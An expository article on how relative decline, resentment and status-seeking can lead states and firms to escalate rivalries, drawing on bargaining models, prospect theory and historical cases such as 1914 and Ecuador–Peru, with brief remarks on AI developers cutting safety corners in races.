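# Relative decline, resentment and escalation in rivalries between states or firms

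## What relative decline, resentment and escalation mean

Most competition between states and between firms is routine. Governments buy weapons and court allies, and companies cut prices and release new products. Occasionally a state or firm does something much more dangerous, which scholars of war and business often explain by relative decline or resentment. In relative decline, an actor that is losing ground to a rival gambles because it expects to be weaker later. In resentment, an actor gambles because earlier clashes have left it hostile to that particular rival. Both explanations may also apply to AI developers (the companies and laboratories that build the most advanced AI models), to governments that compete over AI, and possibly to AI systems themselves (trained models or agents built on them) when they make the decisions.

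Relative decline and resentment are easy to confuse because real cases often contain both. Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, and the gap in capability between the two countries has kept widening in India's favour. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, trace Pakistan's decision to develop nuclear weapons to that defeat and to a perceived need for an equalizer. A Pakistani leader could have wanted the equalizer because of the long-run balance, without any bitterness, or because of bitterness over 1971, with little concern for the balance. The decision looks the same from outside in either case, and evidence for one motive is not evidence for the other.

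### Losing ground while getting richer

Relative decline is a loss of position compared with a rival. It does not require getting poorer. Take an actor with an economy of 100 that grows 2% a year, and a rival with an economy of 50 that grows 8%:

| Year | Actor | Rival | Actor's share of the joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 122 | 108 | 53.0% |
| 13 | 129 | 136 | 48.8% |
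| 20 | 149 | 233 | 38.9% |

The actor grows richer every year and ends up almost 50% richer, but its share falls and the rival overtakes it in the thirteenth year. After $t$ years the actor's share is $1/(1 + 0.5 \times (1.08/1.02)^t)$, where 0.5 is the rival's starting size divided by the actor's. Since 1.08/1.02 is greater than 1, the share shrinks every year whatever the starting sizes, and a bigger head start only delays the year in which the rival overtakes. A company can likewise have record sales and a shrinking market share.

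The size of an economy is only one measure of relative decline, and often not the one leaders worry about. Levy points out in *Preventive War* that Germany in 1914 was most worried about the army Russia would have by 1917, while Japan in 1941 was short of resources and could not keep up with American economic power. In the mid-1930s France feared the growth of the German army and Britain feared the German air force. Some shifts also come in steps, as when a state finishes a strategic railway or gets close to a nuclear weapon, and a smooth growth curve or a general index of national power will miss them.

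The table shows actual decline. Perceived decline is what decision-makers believe, rightly or wrongly, about their relative position and its future. If the actor's officials wrongly believe that the rival is growing at 12%, they will expect it to overtake them in the eighth year and may feel pressure to act that the true figures don't warrant. Officials who never look at the figures may feel no pressure. Colaresi and colleagues note that the Soviet Union was, in hindsight, arguably much less competitive than it seemed during the Cold War, but that leaders act on what they perceive at the time.

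Expected decline is the part of that belief that concerns the future, and an actor can expect to decline while still ahead. According to Levy, German military leaders in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to win a war against Russia and France together. How long leaders expect the decline to last matters too. Levy holds that the critical factor behind Britain's policy of appeasement was its belief in the mid-1930s that Germany's gains would be temporary.

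Expected decline creates what scholars call a preventive motive, a reason to act now because the balance will probably be worse later. Levy distinguishes this from preemption, where a state strikes because it thinks an attack on it is imminent. A state with a preventive motive may face no imminent attack, and the current quarrel matters less than the balance of power. A promise of restraint from the rising side may not help much, because that side cannot bind itself not to use its future strength (the commitment problem).

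### Resentment, and what resembles it

Resentment is lasting hostility toward a particular rival over a past loss, slight or injury that the resentful party considers undeserved. Wolf, in *Resentment in International Relations*, describes it as a "smoldering" ill will, weaker but more durable than anger or hatred, that usually arises when another party seems to have a status it does not deserve. The definition above is a little broader because it also covers lost territory and physical harm.

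Ecuador and Peru are a fairly clear case. They had disputed their border since independence, and in 1941 they went to war over it. Peru thought the outcome had settled the matter in its favour, but according to Colaresi and colleagues, Ecuadorians resented the coercion. In 1995 the two countries fought again on the Cenepa River, and between 500 and 1,500 people died. They then negotiated a compromise that gave Peru the boundary it wanted and Ecuador access to the Amazon Basin. Ecuadorians felt they had avenged 1941 by fighting better this time, which probably made it easier to compromise. Resentment was only one cause of the 1995 fighting. Parts of the border were still unclear, both sides were sending patrols into them, and Ecuador was better prepared than it had been in earlier clashes.

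Several other motives can produce the same behaviour. For example, a state that lost a province to its neighbour thirty years ago might now shell the neighbour's outposts.

- It may be afraid that the neighbour will take a second province. Fear looks forward, and it should fade if the neighbour disarms.
- It may want other neighbours to see that taking its land is expensive. This is a calculated interest in deterring others, and a strike that nobody hears about does nothing for it.
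- It may have a status deficit, a gap between the standing it thinks it deserves and the standing others give it. Recognition from third parties could close the gap, and the state need not blame any one country for it.
- It may resent the neighbour. Then the target matters. Hostility can outlast the threat, and prestige won somewhere else is a poor substitute for getting even.

These overlap. A status deficit turns into resentment once leaders blame a particular rival for it. Speeches are not a reliable guide to a leader's motives either, since a leader acting from calculation may talk about old wrongs because it is popular at home.

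States and companies don't have feelings, so any resentment belongs to the people who decide for them, or to publics whose mood those people have to heed. Researchers who study rivalry between firms accept this, but argue that a few key individuals usually set a firm's strategy, so their motives can show up in what the firm does. That seems reasonable for a company with a dominant chief executive. It is less obvious for a large bureaucracy whose leaders change every few years, because researchers would also have to show how the hostility gets passed on.

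### Who counts as a rival

A rivalry is a relationship in which two actors single each other out as competitors because of past contests, which also affect their present choices. Political scientists have two main ways of identifying rivalries between states.

One way to identify a rivalry is to count armed disputes between the same two states. A common threshold for an "enduring" rivalry is six disputes over at least twenty years. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and label 63 of them enduring.

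Rivalries can also be identified by asking whom leaders themselves regarded as the enemy. Thompson (1995) argued for this approach, and Colaresi and colleagues follow it. They define a strategic rivalry as one in which decision-makers have singled out another state as both a competitor and an enemy that poses an actual or potential military threat. France and Germany after 1955 fall outside this definition because they competed for leadership in Europe but no longer feared each other militarily. Israel and Lebanon fall outside it too, because Israeli leaders do not worry much about the Lebanese army, though they may feel threatened by activity on Lebanese territory. However, two states can be strategic rivals without ever having had an armed dispute.

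The choice between these methods affects what researchers can test. If they identify rivals by counting disputes, rivals will have more disputes partly by definition. Using leaders' perceptions avoids that problem but requires someone to interpret the historical record, and a historian who already knows that two states went to war may find enmity between them more easily.

Most wars have been between rivals, by the perception-based count. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics*, the second chapter of a 2008 book by Colaresi and colleagues, puts strategic rivals on opposite sides in 58 of 75 wars since 1816, and in 21 of 23 since 1945. These figures don't measure how likely a rivalry is to lead to war, and they don't show whether hostility caused the wars or the rivals had something to fight over anyway.

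Research on rivalry between firms emphasizes psychology. *The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) defines rivalry as a subjective relationship that makes a contest matter more to an actor than its objective stakes would explain. Suppose two bidders are equally able to outbid a company, with the same money at stake. If the company cares more about beating one of them because of their shared past, that bidder is its rival. Political scientists generally expect both sides to recognize the rivalry, but Kilduff and colleagues allow that only one side may feel it. Kilduff later argued that a rivalry can keep shaping a firm's decisions after economic competition between the two has subsided. NYU Stern's *“Hot Headed” Business Rivalries Impact Strategic Decision-Making, According to New Paper* summarizes that argument and adds that rivalry can protect a firm against complacency.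 A rivalry may therefore make a firm work harder without making it more dangerous.

### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or possible harm of a contest. Which steps count as escalation depends on the actor.

For a firm, escalation includes breaking the law or fighting a price war that both sides can expect to lose money on, but not an ordinary price cut. Kilduff and colleagues recall that British Airways admitted to a "dirty tricks" campaign against Virgin Atlantic, which included telephoning Virgin's customers to say their flights had been cancelled. They also mention Boston Scientific, which overpaid for Guidant in large part because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. The Guidant bid is a good example of rivalry distorting a decision, but a weaker one of escalation because most of the harm fell on the bidder.

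An AI developer that releases a product sooner is engaging in ordinary competition, but releasing it with weaker safeguards than the company would otherwise have required is escalation. Weaker safeguards increase the possible harm, much of which would fall on people outside the rivalry.

For states, escalation runs from a threat of force up to war, and most statistical work on it uses a single kind of event. A militarized interstate dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the standard dataset, covers 1816 to 2014. Coders start from incidents, meaning single threats, displays or uses of force, and group those that belong together into a dispute. They then give the dispute a hostility level. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation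 (MIC) Codebook*, list the levels for their own corrected version of the data:

| Level | Name | Some of the actions under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No militarized action | |
| 2 | Threat to use force | Threat to blockade, to declare war, to use chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| 3 | Display of force | Show of force, mobilization, nuclear alert, border violation |
| 4 | Use of force | Blockade, seizure, attack, occupation of territory |
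| 5 | War | War battle |

Gibler and Miller warn against reading this list as a ladder. For example, a threat to use chemical weapons sits one level below a border violation. A dispute can also reach level 5 even if none of its incidents does, because the Correlates of War Project can count repeated uses of force together as a war.

The data have other limits for anyone studying who escalates. A dispute's hostility level is the highest that any participant reached, so it does not by itself identify the state that went furthest. When coders cannot tell who started the fighting, Gibler and Miller record a "clash" rather than an "attack". The data exclude covert sabotage because only overt acts count. Gibler and Miller also report thousands of errors in the original dataset, which the Correlates of War Project has partly corrected over successive versions.

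### The two claims, and what would count against them

The decline claim is that an actor losing ground to a rival, or expecting to, is more likely to escalate against that rival than if its position were steady. Because this claim is about likelihood, no single war can prove or disprove it. Levy says he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war.

It would count against this claim if declining actors escalated no more often than comparable actors that were holding steady or rising. That comparison has to include cases of decline without escalation, some of them major. Britain did not fight the United States when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop first the Soviet Union and then China from getting nuclear weapons. States in decline can also arm, find allies or repair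 their economies. Echevarria (2026), in *Strategic Rivalries*, reports that in 15 of 139 rivalries since 1815 one side acknowledged the other's superiority and gave up the contest to avoid war. Leaders' beliefs can also count against the claim. If leaders thought their state was doing fine when they attacked, decline did not motivate them, even if the data show that the state was declining.

The hostility claim is that an actor still hostile from past clashes is more likely to escalate than an actor in the same situation without that past. In *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, Colaresi and Thompson (2002) state the idea behind this kind of research, which is that conflict works differently inside a rivalry than outside one.

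The hostility claim is hard to test because it compares states "in the same situation", and two states that fought over a border last decade usually still share that border. If they fight again, the border may explain both wars, and the bitterness in between may have added nothing. The claim would be much weaker if past clashes stopped predicting new ones once researchers compared pairs with similar disputes, strength and reasons to fear each other. It would also be weaker if old enemies stood down as soon as the practical incentives changed, with no sign of a grudge holding them back.

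Even if past clashes predict new ones after all those adjustments, resentment is only one possible reason. Leaders may have learned from the earlier clashes that the rival breaks its word, and even a leader who felt no hostility would take that into account. Evidence for resentment in particular would be actors accepting losses to hurt a specific rival when doing so neither makes them safer nor impresses anyone else.

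## Why a rational actor losing ground might escalate

A government that feels no bitterness toward its rival and judges the balance of power correctly might still start a war because it is losing ground. It isn't obvious why, because war is destructive, and if both sides can foresee roughly how it would end, they could agree on that outcome now without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. He argues that an explanation has to show not only that a leader expected to gain from fighting, but also why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred.

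### The bargain that should exist

In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. The range of such splits is $40 wide, the sum of the two players' costs.

More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability $p$, and war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share is between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$. This is true even if one side is much stronger, so weakness gets a state a worse deal but does not by itself cause a war. A player with a 90% chance of winning the $100 would insist on at least $70, but its opponent would rather take the remaining $30 than fight.

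Fearon assumes that rational leaders recognize that there is one true probability of victory, that they do not enjoy gambling over what is at stake, and that the stakes can be divided. He thinks the third assumption rarely fails. Princes used to buy and sell land, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Even the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War, could in principle have alternated between the two candidates, although convention made that unworkable. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) goes further and treats indivisible stakes as a problem of trust, because the two sides could always agree to draw lots, but the loser might not honour the result.

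Leaders may also disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example are certain of victory, each will demand at least $80 and no split will satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would not disagree like this, so one side must know something that the other doesn't, such as the quality of its army. Telling the other side may not help, because every state has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a war plan may ruin it.

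Fearon notes that a state in apparent decline may go to war hoping to show that it is stronger than others believe. Its leaders would be fighting because they are confident in their strength, whereas leaders who start a preventive war believe that the decline is real.

### The commitment problem in two years

War can also break out when both sides agree about the balance of power and where it is heading. In a simple model, states A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide in each of two years. A is declining, so it would win a war this year with probability $p_H$ and next year with the lower probability $p_L$. A war imposes one-time costs of $c_A$ on A and $c_B$ on B, and the winner takes the prize in every remaining year.

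A's leaders can work backwards from next year:

1. Next year, B will accept any split that gives it at least what it could get by fighting, which is $1 - p_L - c_B$. If A makes the final offer, A can keep the rest, $p_L + c_B$.
2. This year, the most that B can give A is the whole prize, 1. Peace is therefore worth at most $1 + p_L + c_B$ to A.
3. War this year is worth $2p_H - c_A$ to A, because the winner takes both prizes.

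A fights if war is worth more than the best possible peace, which after rearranging is

$$2p_H - p_L - (c_A + c_B) > 1$$

Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning now and war costs each side 0.1:

| A's chance of winning next year | Left side of the condition | A's value for war now | Best peace A can get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no decline) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Bargain |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Bargain |
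| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | War |

The war in the last row leaves both sides worse off. If A took 0.8 of the prize in both years, it would get 1.6 in total and B would get 0.4. Fighting gives them 1.5 and 0.3. But next year B could get 0.6 by going to war, so it would have no reason to settle for the 0.2 it had promised to accept. B's leaders might be sincere when they make the promise, but A's leaders know what B will want once it is stronger, and B has no way to bind itself to the promise.

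The condition can also be written as

$$p_H - p_L > (1 - p_H) + (c_A + c_B)$$

A has a reason to fight only if its chance of winning will fall by more than B's present chance of winning plus the total cost of war. At $p_H = 0.8$, that is a fall of more than 0.4. If A's chance were only 0.5 today, it would have to fall by more than 0.7, which is impossible. So in this model, only an actor that is still strong has a reason to fight. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy likewise expects weaker states to act on the preventive motive only rarely, because it depends on a good chance of winning now at an acceptable cost.

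The result depends on who makes the final offer. In the calculation A makes it, which is the most favourable case for peace. If B makes it, A gets only $p_L - c_A$ next year. The costs then cancel out, and A fights whenever $2p_H - p_L > 1$. At $p_L = 0.5$ the left side is 1.1, so A fights in the table's middle row instead of reaching a bargain.

Two years is also a short future. In Fearon's own model the years go on forever and the rising state makes all the demands. Each year counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the year before. If the rising state's chance of winning increases from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and stays there, the declining state attacks when

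$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1 - \delta)^2$$

where $c$ is the declining state's cost of war. With $\delta = 0.9$, suppose the rising state's chance goes from 0.2 to 0.3. The left side is 0.07 and the right side is $0.01c$, so the declining state attacks unless a war would cost it at least seven times the yearly prize. The same shift would not come close to causing a war in the two-year version. A permanent loss of position is worth fighting over even if it is small, because the war is paid for once and the loss comes back every year.

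### Fear of war or fear of the peace

Fearon concludes that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would never have invaded the United States, but its control over oil would have given it a great deal of leverage.

Levy's account of the preventive motive is broader than Fearon's. The factors he says strengthen it include the expected rate of decline, how far behind the state expects to end up, and the probability of a future war. The probability of a future war has no role in Fearon's model, but it seems to have mattered to some leaders. Levy quotes Moltke, the German chief of staff, as saying in 1912, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better."

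Both fears could have been present before 1914. Fearon describes how a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary was vulnerable, without attacking Germany or Austria. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Still, Fearon doubts that this logic alone produced the war. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the preventive motive probably made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't.

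These fears require different kinds of reassurance. A credible pledge not to attack would help with Moltke's worry, but it would do little for a government that expects to be pressured for concessions in every future negotiation.

These models also give a declining state only two choices, to fight or to give in, although a real state could instead find allies or repair its economy. Levy suspects that great powers are reluctant to trust their long-term security to allies, and economic recovery takes time. A rational state would still compare war with these options, so the models probably make war look more likely than it is.

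### Slow shifts and hidden ones

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in three situations: preventive wars, first strikes that give the attacker an advantage, and bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. In the third situation, even a small concession can be dangerous. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there once the islands had improved his position.

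A relatively slow shift in power can also cause a war if it persists, even though the rising state can offer a concession to make up for each year's loss. Krainin (2015) shows this in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* with a model in which the shift can run over any number of periods. One explanation is that in any year the rising state can concede at most what is then in dispute, while the losses the declining state foresees may add up over decades.

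Krainin also shows that the war may come only after a delay. A state whose chance of winning will stay at 80% for ten years and then collapse has little reason to fight in the first year. It can accept a favorable settlement for most of the decade and attack shortly before the collapse. A researcher who looked for wars only in the first few years after the decline became visible would miss this war.

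In all of these models, neither state chooses the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in military power. Kocher illustrates this in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* with Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew fast relative to the American one in the 1980s. Neither built a powerful military, and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran's economy, by contrast, was if anything falling further behind, but an Iranian nuclear weapon would have transformed its relationship with the United States.

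If a shift in power comes from a state's decision to arm, a rival may be able to deter it. New weapons take years to build, and a rival that can see the work under way can strike before they are ready. A state that knows this does better not to start, because it would pay for the weapons and face a war before it could use them. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails when military investments are perfectly transparent. When rivals cannot see the investment, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons only once they are ready. Its rivals, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence.

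The two-year example can show how little evidence of secret arming it might take for A to attack. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning now and suspects B of secretly building weapons that would cut this to 30%. If A waits, it keeps 0.8 of this year's prize and learns the truth before bargaining next year, when it will get 0.9 if B was not arming and 0.4 if it was. Waiting is therefore worth 1.7 if B is not arming and 1.2 if it is, compared with 1.5 for war now. A does better to attack once it puts the probability of secret arming above 40%. If it attacks at 50%, half the time B will have been building nothing. An offer from B of more of this year's prize would prove little, because B could make the same offer while secretly arming.

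Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration suspected a nuclear programme that did not exist. The political scientist David Lake, quoted in the discussion below Kocher's essay, objected that there was hardly any uncertainty in Washington, because everyone in the administration, and nearly everyone outside it, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If Lake is right, Iraq is a weaker example, because a model of rational doubt does not explain why a government misjudged the evidence and became certain of something false.

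Kocher takes Debs and Monteiro's paper to mean that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war at all, which seems too strong. A threat to strike can deter a weapons programme, but it is much harder to deter economic growth, and Krainin's result covers slow shifts of that kind. Debs and Monteiro's argument does suggest that the most abrupt shifts, which look most dangerous in theory, often won't happen if everyone can foresee them.

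Uncertainty about future power can make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and they keep updating their estimates. The commitment problem can still cause war, but less often than in models where states know exactly how power will shift. This seems plausible, because a government that is unsure whether its decline will continue has a reason to wait, as Britain did in the mid-1930s when it thought Germany's gains would be temporary.

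### Taking risks when already behind

In the two-year model, an actor with a poor chance of winning has no reason to fight. It may still have a reason to gamble if only first place counts.

Suppose a competitor has 7 points and one move left, and its rival has finished with 10. The competitor can play safe and gain 1 point, or gamble, gaining 5 points with probability 0.2 and losing 5 otherwise.

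| Move | Final score | Average score | Chance of beating 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Gamble | 12 or 2 | 4 | 20% |

The gamble loses 3 points on average, while the safe move gains 1. But if only finishing first matters, the competitor should still gamble, because playing safe guarantees defeat and losing by 8 points is no worse than losing by 2.

The competitor takes risks with points because doing so maximizes its chance of winning the prize, which requires no emotion or bias. Someone who looked only at the scores might think it enjoys risk, but Fearon points out that an attitude to risk is always relative to some measure. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat gains and losses, can explain risk-taking even when the prize is not winner-take-all.

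An actor has reason to gamble only if it cannot win safely, whether or not it is declining. With 9.5 points, the competitor would win by playing safe. With 7 points and several moves left against a rival who was standing still, it could catch up one point at a time. If the rival had 13 points, neither safe play nor the available gamble would be enough, and the competitor would have to find a riskier gamble or give up. Falling further behind can therefore make an actor more reckless, until the gap is so large that it quits.

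The commitment problem and the losing gamble predict escalation at different stages of decline. A preventive attacker is usually still ahead and fights because it will probably win, whereas a trailing competitor gambles because it would probably lose otherwise. If a study finds that declining actors take more risks, their strength at the time helps show which explanation fits.

A state's leader may be closer to a winner-take-all contest than the state itself, which in most disputes keeps its territory and government even if it loses. Levy notes that economic decline often weakens a government at home as well as the country abroad, and historians have argued that German and Austrian leaders in 1914 feared both military decline and disorder at home. A leader who expects to lose office under any acceptable settlement may take a gamble that is bad for the country. Companies face a similar contest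 when the first to patent an invention takes most of the profit, and in formal models of AI races, skimping on safety is a similar gamble.

In the example, the competitor bears all the losses from a failed gamble. If outsiders bear some of them, the competitor has no reason within the contest to count that share, so a gamble that seriously harms other people looks just as attractive as one that harms no one else.

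### What would remove the danger

Verification helps most when the problem is suspicion. In the secret-arming example, inspections that lowered A's estimate from 50% to 30% would be enough to prevent the attack. They would not help in the two-year example in the table, where both sides already know everything but nothing can force B to keep its promise. That problem requires an outside party that can enforce the deal. It is probably less severe between firms, partly because companies can sign contracts that courts will uphold, and a declining company can sell itself to the rising one. But some of what companies compete over, such as who makes the next discovery, is hard to write into a contract.

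A smaller or slower shift in power can also help prevent war, so the rising side may benefit from limiting its own growth. Suppose B could limit its growth in strength so that A's chance next year was 45% instead of 30%. A would then accept 0.95 of this year's prize, and B would end up with 0.5 over the two years, compared with 0.3 from war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation as a limit of this kind. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack. The limit has to be hard to undo, however, because otherwise A would be relying on another promise from B.

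Dividing the stakes helps if the actors are fighting over something only one of them seems able to have. States can add money to a settlement or link it to other issues, and firms can license a technology or share a market where the law allows it.

A prize for second place discourages a trailing competitor from gambling only if a failed gamble would lose it. If the runner-up gets the same amount whatever its score, the trailing competitor will still gamble, because it collects the second prize even when the gamble fails. But if the runner-up is paid only for finishing with at least 8 points, which the safe move secures and a failed gamble does not, the prize can make the safe move better. With a first prize of 100 and a 0.2 chance that the gamble wins it, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so any second prize above 20 is enough.

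Some of these remedies can work against each other. Inspections can calm a suspicious state, but a competitor that had thought the contest was close might learn from them that it can no longer win without taking risks.

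## How loss, lost standing and resentment could raise risk-taking

The leaders in Fearon's and Powell's models care only about what they will end up with. Real leaders may also care about what they used to have, how others rank them, and who is to blame for a loss. Any of these concerns could lead them to take a risk they would otherwise reject, but each concern implies different predictions about when they will act and against whom.

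### Measuring from what one used to have

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and not by what they finally hold. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much people value a gain or loss of size $x$:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

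The exponent of 0.88 means each further unit gained or lost matters a little less than the one before, and the weight of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who chose between sure sums and gambles of up to $400. The students got a flat fee, so their choices did not affect how much they earned.

Suppose a company with 50% of a market is losing ground to a rival. It can accept a deal that leaves it with 40%, or start a price war that is equally likely to leave it with 50% or 30%. The average result is 40% either way. Its choice depends on the share from which its managers measure:

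| Reference point | Value of the deal | Value of the price war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, what it has now | −17.1 | −15.7 | Price war |
| 40%, what it has come to expect | 0 | −4.7 | Deal |
| 30%, what it feared | 7.6 | 7.0 | Deal |

In the top row the company chooses between a sure loss of 10 points and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. Losing 20 is only 1.84 times as bad as losing 10, because the second 10 points hurt less than the first, so the gamble is the better option. People often explain reckless behaviour by saying that losses loom larger than gains, but the weight of 2.25 on losses multiplies both options here and doesn't affect the choice. In the middle row, where the company could win or lose 10 points, that weight makes it more cautious.

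These figures leave out the other part of the theory, which is that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. Including this weighting, Tversky and Kahneman find that a sure loss of $100 is about as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, which loses $128 on average. The students in their study leaned towards gambling in 87% of choices when the chance of loss was at least 50%, but in only 20% when it was 10% or less. So an actor that considers its decline nearly certain should be willing to gamble, while one that considers it very unlikely should behave more like someone buying insurance.

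The effect on bargaining can be fairly small. In Fearon's $100 example, each of the two players would accept any share above $30, which left a $40 range of possible deals. If each sees the whole $100 as already its own, the value function raises that minimum to about $32 and narrows the range to about $35. Probability weighting narrows it further, to about $26. Two countries that both regard a province as theirs should therefore find it harder to agree on how to divide it, but there is still a deal that both prefer to war.

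### Choosing the reference point afterwards

Almost everything in the company example depended on the reference point, which prospect theory does not specify. Tversky and Kahneman say that there is no formal theory of framing, the stage at which people decide what counts as a gain or a loss. If the company starts a price war, a researcher can say that its managers were measuring from 50%. If they sign the deal instead, the researcher can say that they had got used to 40%, so neither outcome tests the explanation.

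Decision-makers usually have several plausible reference points. Managers might measure from last year's share, this year's target or the rival's share. Those at a growing company that misses an ambitious target could feel that they are losing, while those at a shrinking company that had feared bankruptcy could feel relieved. According to the encyclopedia article *Prospect theory*, Rose McDermott applied the theory to several American foreign-policy decisions, including the 1980 attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. That attempt looks like a gamble to recover a loss if American officials were measuring from before the hostages were taken, but it looks different if they had come to see the captivity as normal, because then a failed rescue was the loss to avoid.

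To test the theory, researchers need evidence of the reference point that is independent of the choice they want to explain, such as a target set the year before or private papers written before the crisis. They also need to know how fast leaders adjust to a loss. If they adjust within a few years, prospect theory predicts more risk-taking soon after the loss and less later. The timing differs for the preventive motive because it depends on losses that leaders still expect.

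### Using force to repair standing

A government can also feel that it is losing when nobody has taken anything material from it. Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, discuss the theory of status deficits that Jonathan Renshon set out in his book *Fighting for Status*. It works roughly like this:

1. A government compares its standing with that of its peers, which are usually a group of states connected to it by geography or history, not the whole world.
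2. It decides that they rank it below what its capabilities deserve.
3. It looks for a public and dramatic way to change their minds, and a military conflict is both.
4. It picks an opponent that ranks at least as high but is militarily weaker, so that it can do better than observers expect.
5. The observers see the result and move it up.

In Renshon's account, leaders use force because they think it will change what other governments believe, so they need not be angry. They may attack one state to impress another. Levy argues that Japan went to war with China in 1894 largely so that the Europeans would recognize it as a great power.

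Choosing a comparison group raises some of the same difficulty as choosing a reference point. In Renshon's account, Germany before 1914 compared itself with Britain and France. Kathleen Powers, another contributor to the roundtable, replies that German leaders talked about leaving the European powers to join a separate tier of "World Powers". A researcher who is free to choose between such groups can find a status deficit for many states.

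Germany's conduct over Morocco fits the theory reasonably well. In 1905 and 1911 it threatened war over a country that, according to Joslyn Barnhart, it had no interest in acquiring. It did no fighting, so other governments can't have learned much about its army from the crises. Barnhart suggests they learned how badly Germany wanted to be treated as a world power and how much it would risk for that. But Levy points out that in 1911 and 1912 Germany gave up its naval race with Britain, which it could not win. That could be seen as a great power refusing to fight for status.

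Leaders' own words often don't show whether they were more concerned with status or power. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would "take second place among the Powers". Renshon treats this as evidence that Russia cared mostly about status. Levy thinks Sazonov was afraid that Russia would lose its reputation for resolve, which would reduce its influence in the Balkans and weaken its position in the balance of power. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov said little about status and much about the balance of power. Levy's reading seems better supported, though one report is thin evidence.

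### Whether force earns any prestige

In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, Mercer (2017) disputes the last step of the theory, in which observers rank the state higher. He argues that policymakers do not investigate what other governments think of them. They feel proud of their state and take that pride as evidence that others admire it. But other governments have political and psychological reasons to explain away its achievements. Mercer's evidence comes from the South African War of 1899–1902, and he advises states not to pursue prestige because they cannot get it.

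Renshon found that states rise in diplomatic rank after starting wars, and especially after winning them. But Røren, in *The Belligerent Bear*, reports that Steven Ward traced this result to a modelling error. Once Ward corrected it, the gain from starting a war disappeared and the gain from winning one shrank. Røren adds that seeking status may disappoint because status is relative, so peers who are happy with the present ranking have an incentive to withhold recognition from anyone trying to climb.

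Røren still thinks Mercer goes too far, because states belong to several "clubs" that admire different things. His main case is Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. He read American opinion pieces from 2010 to 2019 and found that their writers described Russia as a fallen superpower before the annexation, but by 2019 mostly described it as a rival great power alongside China and the United States. The G-8, a group of large industrial economies, threw Russia out over the annexation, while Russia's standing in the UN Security Council did not change.

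Whether this answers Mercer depends on how status is defined. Barry O'Neill, in the roundtable by Levy and colleagues, argues that status requires esteem and a shared belief that the holder deserves deference. American columnists who began calling Russia a great power may have feared it more without esteeming it. Under O'Neill's definition, Røren has shown that using force can make others take a state more seriously as a rival. That is less than prestige, but it may be enough for some leaders.

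Even if Mercer is right about what leaders gain by fighting for prestige, they may go on doing it, because their decision depends on what they expect to gain. If they judge success by their own pride, they may never learn that others were not impressed. They may also benefit at home if they persuade voters that a victory has raised the country's standing, whatever foreign governments think. *Rational Illusions* (Beaumont, 2025), which examines the same South African War, argues that domestic fights over what international status is can shape policy.

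### Resentment and the wish to harm

Resentment starts with blame. When a country loses a province to a neighbour rather than to an earthquake, its people have someone to blame, and if they think the neighbour cheated, they may want it to suffer even if they suffer too. General recognition would not satisfy a leader who resents a rival in this way.

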